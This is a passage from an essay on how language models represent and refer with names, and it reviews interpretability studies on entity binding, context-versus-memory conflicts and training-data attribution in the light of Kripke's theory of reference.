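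In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's internal state for a name combines with different questions. They changed the name in one question, recorded how the internal state changed, and added that change to the model's state as it processed a different question about the original entity. If the state works like a concept, the model should respond as if the second question contained the new name.

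In their example, they replace SLIB, a piece of software, with JDeveloper, which was developed by Oracle and written in Java. One question asks for the developer and the other for the programming language. For each question, the researchers calculated

c = log P(its own answer) − log P(the other question's answer),

and then how much c changed. Suppose that really changing the name raises c by 3 for the developer question and by 1 for the language question. Half the sum, 2, measures how far each question moved toward its own answer. Half the difference, 1, measures how far both moved toward "Oracle". Now suppose the transferred state changes c by +2 and −2. Half the sum is zero, so the transfer has made "Oracle" more likely everywhere without helping the model tell the two questions apart.

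The smallest models' results looked rather like that. Compared with predicting no change, transferring a change from questions about one relation to a question about the other reduced the prediction error by 45 per cent for a small Qwen model and 49 per cent for a small Llama model. But for the Llama model, the error in the question-specific part rose by 11 per cent. Larger Qwen and Llama models passed tests of the question-specific part in a later round. In the small models' original runs, the scored answers had a typical total probability of one in 40,000 at best, so the models would not normally have given them.

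The model's internal state for a name partly carries over from one sentence to another, which counts against the idea that the model handles each sentence separately. In small models, though, much of what carries over looks more like an association between JDeveloper and Oracle than a concept the model can combine with different questions.

### Keeping a new name attached to its bearer

A model can also pick up a name from its input. When a user introduces an aardvark called Napoleon, the model has to group what she says about him and keep it separate from what she says about her other pets. Researchers call this binding. It resembles the mental file that Kamp's student opens for Lavoisier, except that the model's file lasts only as long as the conversation.

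Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives a name and its attributes a matching internal tag. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it would tag Pete and jam with 0, and Ann and pie with 1. When asked what Ann loves, it would retrieve the food with her tag. If each state carries its tag with it, swapping the positions of the states for "jam" and "pie" should make no difference, and they found that it made none.

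Changing the tag alone should make the model give the wrong food. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to test this. Researchers average the model's states over many questions about the first name in a list, do the same for the second name, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the difference to the state for a question about a name left out of the averages. If the answer flips, the tag doesn't belong to any particular name.

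Later work suggests that the tags are partly just positions. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small part of the state encodes the order in which names and attributes appear, and that changing it changes the binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, then showed that position is not enough. They used pairs of lists such as these:

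- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. The question is about Tim.
- **Changed:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. The question is about Ann.

Researchers copied the model's state at the end of the changed question into its run on the original question. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains.

| What the copied state contains | New answer to the original question |
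|---|---|
| The position of the answer, second in the list | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |

All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion weights, used a mixture of position, the name and the direct pointer. In lists of twenty groups, position explained almost all of the smallest Gemma model's answers about the first and last groups, but only about 20 per cent of its answers about the middle ones. For the middle groups, the model relied more on the name and the direct pointer, and many of its remaining answers came from groups near the right one.

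The use of the name matters most for reference, because the model finds the information the text gives *under that name*, much as someone might look up Lavoisier in an index. A model that relied only on position could copy a neighbouring customer's credit score into a letter to George Smith, and the letter would be false even though it was still about Smith.

Binding can keep the user's "Napoleon" in one continuous use throughout a conversation, but it can't by itself connect a name to anybody outside the text. A model binds Ann to pie the same way whether Ann is a real person or a character in an exercise.

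### Following the prompt or the training

When a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, something inside the model has to let the new use win. Wang looked for it in five small models, using definitions such as "small means big". Wang copied states from the control prompt, which again defined a more neutral word, into the conflicting one and measured

recovery = (patched score − conflict score) / (control score − conflict score),

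where the score is the new meaning's lead over the familiar association. Zero means that the copied states did nothing, and 1 means that they removed the interference completely.

Copying the states for the word in the definition, its new meaning, and the word in the later question gave a recovery of 0.92 to 1.06. When Wang instead took the state for the new meaning from a different definition, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The familiar association became weaker either way, but with the wrong state the new meaning weakened even more. So to follow a redefinition, a model has to retain the new use as well as suppress the old one. However, the substituted states usually came from a different word, so some of the drop in recovery may be due to the wrong word rather than a broken link with the definition.

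Nobody has found a general mechanism that determines whether a model follows the prompt or its training. Earlier researchers identified attention heads that promote answers from the prompt and others that promote answers from memory, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that such heads can exchange roles when the conflict changes slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides*, which studied conflicts within the training data, found no heads dedicated to resolving them and suggests that separate circuits may store the competing facts. Models may also sometimes appear to follow the prompt without responding to its content. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a 2024 test of six models found that in over 60 per cent of cases, adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them abandon an answer they had learned in training.

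A functionalist would want to find what governs whether the model follows a source. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found an internal state that does this to a small degree. They told models either that the grass is definitely purple or that there is an unverified rumour that it is, then asked what colour it is. The models accepted the confident claim much more often. Using prompts with true claims, they had already found a direction in the models' internal states that separates confident from doubtful wording. They then swapped the values along that direction between matching prompts and left the rest of each state unchanged.

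The effects of the exchange on the two prompts added up to 68 per cent of the gap between them in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo. A complete reversal would have scored 200 per cent, so a typical exchange moved a model about a third of the way at most. Exchanges along random directions did almost nothing. Directions based on the credibility of the source or on cited evidence also worked across different wordings. "I am certain" had hardly any more effect on Qwen than "I might be wrong".

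Of these results, this one comes closest to a mechanism for deference, because the state affects how much a claim counts and not what the claim is. But the claims were about grass, and an intention to defer about names would have to govern whose use of a word the model follows. The researchers also found that a model can represent authority without using it. In questions about countries and states, they could read a claim's authority from the model almost perfectly, but changing the direction that represents authority at any one layer had very little effect on the model's choice. That test may have been too weak to find an effect, since the successful exchanges covered eight layers at once.

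Even a clear effect would not show what kind of attitude the state belongs to. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the goal of a running log of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. Current methods do not produce such a log, because finding a circuit does not by itself reveal which attitude it is part of. The authority direction could be part of an intention to follow good sources, a belief about which sources are good, or a habit of continuing confident text confidently. To tell which, a functionalist has to find out what else the state does, such as whether it leads the model to look for a better source when a claim is doubtful.

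### Tracing a use back to its texts

So far, none of this shows which texts a state came from. Influence functions are the best-known way to estimate that. They ask how much worse the model would predict a particular output if developers had trained it without a particular document. Retraining for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate the answer:

increase in loss ≈ (1/n) g_output · H⁻¹ g_document.

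Here n is the number of training documents. Each g is a gradient, which gives how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on the corresponding text, and H describes how those gradients change as the weights move. The score is high when learning from the document moved the weights in a direction that also lowered the loss on the output.

Ideally, texts about Peano would score highly for "Peano", but a text about Richard Dedekind might too, because it discusses the same axioms. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier work on pre-training data for not checking whether a document scores highly because of some other feature that tends to occur alongside the one under study. The remedy is to train a second model without the documents that are supposed to matter and confirm that it lacks the behaviour. To trace "George Smith" in a conversation about cameras, one could remove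 the texts about the chemist, then those about the physicist, and see which removal changes the model's use of the name.

Another approach is to invent the facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) attaches some of its facts to new tokens, so only the documents that state a fact can be its source. It also notes that simple keyword search beat gradient methods on some earlier tests and lost to them on others. Keyword search would be little use for a shared name, since it would return texts about every George Smith. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly toward an output and slightly away from it, then see which training texts become easier or harder to predict. Their method did better than earlier ones, but they call the general problem open.

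A name's state can also keep a trace of when the model was trained on it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, gave famous people made-up names and trained a small Llama model on six groups of these names, one after another. A probe could tell names in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for names not used to train the probe. Training the model again on an earlier group moved that group's names to the "most recent" end of the scale. After thirty more rounds of training on all the groups mixed together, the probe was still right 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

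On Kripke's account, a speaker doesn't need such a record to refer, but it could help a model prefer newer usage, as people do when they stop calling Pluto a planet. With extra training, the model could report when it had learned a name, and was correct about 80 per cent of the time. This shows that the information is accessible, but not that a model uses it to decide whose usage to follow.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closest to linking a state with its sources. It traces individual neurons, attention heads and features to the training texts that shaped them, and checks the results by removing or adding such texts during pre-training. This method could show whether the Obama cell came from texts about Obama, and whether texts about the city and texts about the football club both shaped the cell for Madrid.

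But even perfect tracing would not show deference, because history books about the emperor would score highly for both Kripke's aardvark owner and the schoolchild. Researchers could test which of the two a model resembles by asking it to name an aardvark until it picks "Napoleon". They could then suppress the state that the model uses for the emperor and see whether it still writes correctly about the aardvark. If it does, and suppressing a different state disrupts only what it writes about the aardvark, the model has something like the second concept that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say Lucy would need for her pet.
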